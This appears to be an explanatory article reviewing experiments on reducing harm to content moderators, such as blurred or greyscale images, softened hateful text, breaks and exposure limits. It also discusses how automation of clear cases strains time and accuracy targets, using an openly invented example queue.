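Meta lets moderators blur pictures or view them in greyscale, in the hope that seeing less detail will distress them less. To test this, Lewitzka and colleagues randomly assigned 309 people, few of whom had worked as moderators, to judge 32 pictures in their normal form, in greyscale or with a fixed blur. Mood worsened and anxiety rose by about the same amount in all three groups. Neither blurring nor greyscale reduced unwanted memories of the pictures afterwards.

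In a second experiment, 365 people chose whether to see the pictures in normal, blurred or grey form. Seventy percent chose normal pictures, and about half of those said they wanted to judge accurately. People who chose blurred or grey pictures believed this had softened the impact, but their mood and anxiety were no better. They also found their unwanted memories more distressing, perhaps because more sensitive people had chosen the modified pictures. A company that asked its moderators whether blurring helped could therefore easily get the wrong answer.

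Accuracy hardly changed. People identified an average of 13.6 of the 14 clear violations when the pictures were normal and 13.4 or 13.5 when they were modified. But the researchers had replaced or adjusted any blurred picture that people couldn't make out in a pilot test, and clear violations are the cases that automation removes. The result is little evidence of how blurring affects accuracy on disputed pictures, where the right decision may depend on a small detail.

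Earlier experiments had more encouraging but mixed results. Lewitzka and colleagues describe a 2019 study by Karunakaran and Ramakrishan, in which real moderators worked with normal pictures for two weeks and then with modified ones for two more. Greyscale improved their positive mood, while blurring reduced it and annoyed them. Neither changed their negative mood. Everyone saw the normal pictures first, so the moderators may have felt better in the greyscale weeks partly because they expected to.

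Being able to adjust a blur filter may matter more than the blur itself. In a 2020 experiment by Anubrata Das and colleagues, people who could adjust the blur with a slider finished in a better mood than people who saw unblurred pictures, but people with a fixed blur did not. Blurring only part of a picture may also help. *Mitigating Viewer Impact from Disturbing Imagery using AI Filters* (2023) reports that this reduced distress by about 26 percent, and that 103 of 107 participants could still tell what the picture showed. However, deciding whether a picture breaks a rule is harder than recognising what it shows.

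### Softer words and other protections

Written abuse is harder to blur because the harm is in the meaning. Park and colleagues built a tool that hides which group a hateful comment attacks and rewrites the insults in milder language. They had 80 people moderate 100 comments, some with the original wording and others with different versions of the tool. The tool didn't improve participants' mood or reduce their fatigue, although in interviews participants called it a useful buffer.

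Accuracy stayed between 75 and 80 percent in every group, and people who saw the rewritten insults caught slightly more of the hate speech. They also rated the comments as less severe, which could cause problems on a platform that uses severity ratings to decide which posts to handle first.

Other ideas have done no better. McDonough and colleagues asked 100 people to imagine a sheet of bulletproof glass between themselves and the pictures, as some guides for journalists recommend. These participants had as many unwanted memories and as much anxiety as 102 people who received no such advice. McDonough and colleagues also report that in *Awe Versus Aww*, a 2022 experiment with experienced moderators, viewing pictures of subjects such as baby animals during breaks even increased stress.

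All these experiments were short, and most of the participants weren't moderators. A tool that makes no difference over half an hour might still help someone who uses it every day for a year. But companies that offer blurring or cheerful pictures as protection have little evidence that these measures work, which makes it more important to reduce how much harmful material moderators see.

### Limits on exposure

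An employer could limit the time each moderator spends on distressing content. Gauthier and colleagues recommend this, but no experiment seems to have randomly assigned moderators to different limits and measured their health and accuracy. A platform could run one by giving some moderators two hours of such content a day and others four, with ordinary work such as spam for the rest of the shift.

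Automation may make it harder to limit the time moderators spend on distressing content. Gauthier and colleagues surveyed moderators through foreign contractors and found that they spent an average of three hours a day on such content. A moderator who works eight hours with a three-hour limit needs five hours of other work. Spam and other mild posts may make the limit affordable by filling that time. If AI takes those posts, the employer has to find her different work, pay her for shorter days or raise the limit.

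Breaks are another option. Mihalache and Szostak say that complex or emotionally taxing work may require breaks of 20 minutes or more. They suggest software that prompts moderators to stop after a set amount of exposure and lets them adjust the timing. But quotas can make breaks harder to take, and in Spence and colleagues' first survey, moderators who felt bad about taking breaks were more distressed.

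### Time and accuracy targets

Spence and DeMarco report that moderators often have about 10 to 30 seconds to decide on a post. Lewitzka and colleagues cite workloads of 700 to 2,000 items a day and an accuracy target of 98 percent. A moderator who reviews 2,000 items in an eight-hour shift without breaks has about 14 seconds for each.

These targets become harder to meet when software takes the clear cases. Suppose a moderator reviews 80 clear posts and 20 ambiguous ones. She spends 10 seconds on each clear post and judges 99.5 percent of them correctly. She spends a minute on each ambiguous post and judges 92 percent of those correctly.

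| Invented moderation queue | Before automation | After AI takes 60 clear posts |
|---|---|---|
| Clear posts | 80 | 20 |
| Ambiguous posts | 20 | 20 |
| Average time per post | 20 seconds | 35 seconds |
| Accuracy | 98% | 95.8% |

The moderator works as well as before but now misses a 98 percent target. If her employer still expects an average of 20 seconds, she has to cut her time on each ambiguous post from a minute to 30 seconds, which will probably lead to more mistakes. No published experiment seems to have tested how time targets affect moderators' decisions. Researchers could test this cheaply by giving people the same disputed posts with different time limits. Doing so both early and late in a shift would also measure the effect of fatigue.

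For some posts, it isn't clear what counts as a mistake. When Lewitzka and colleagues tested ten disputed pictures, the share of people who thought a picture broke the rules ranged from 35 to 89 percent. If opinion on a picture splits 60 to 40, two people who judge it independently will agree only 52 percent of the time. A company that checks a moderator's decisions against a colleague's would mark her wrong on nearly half of such pictures, however carefully she looked.
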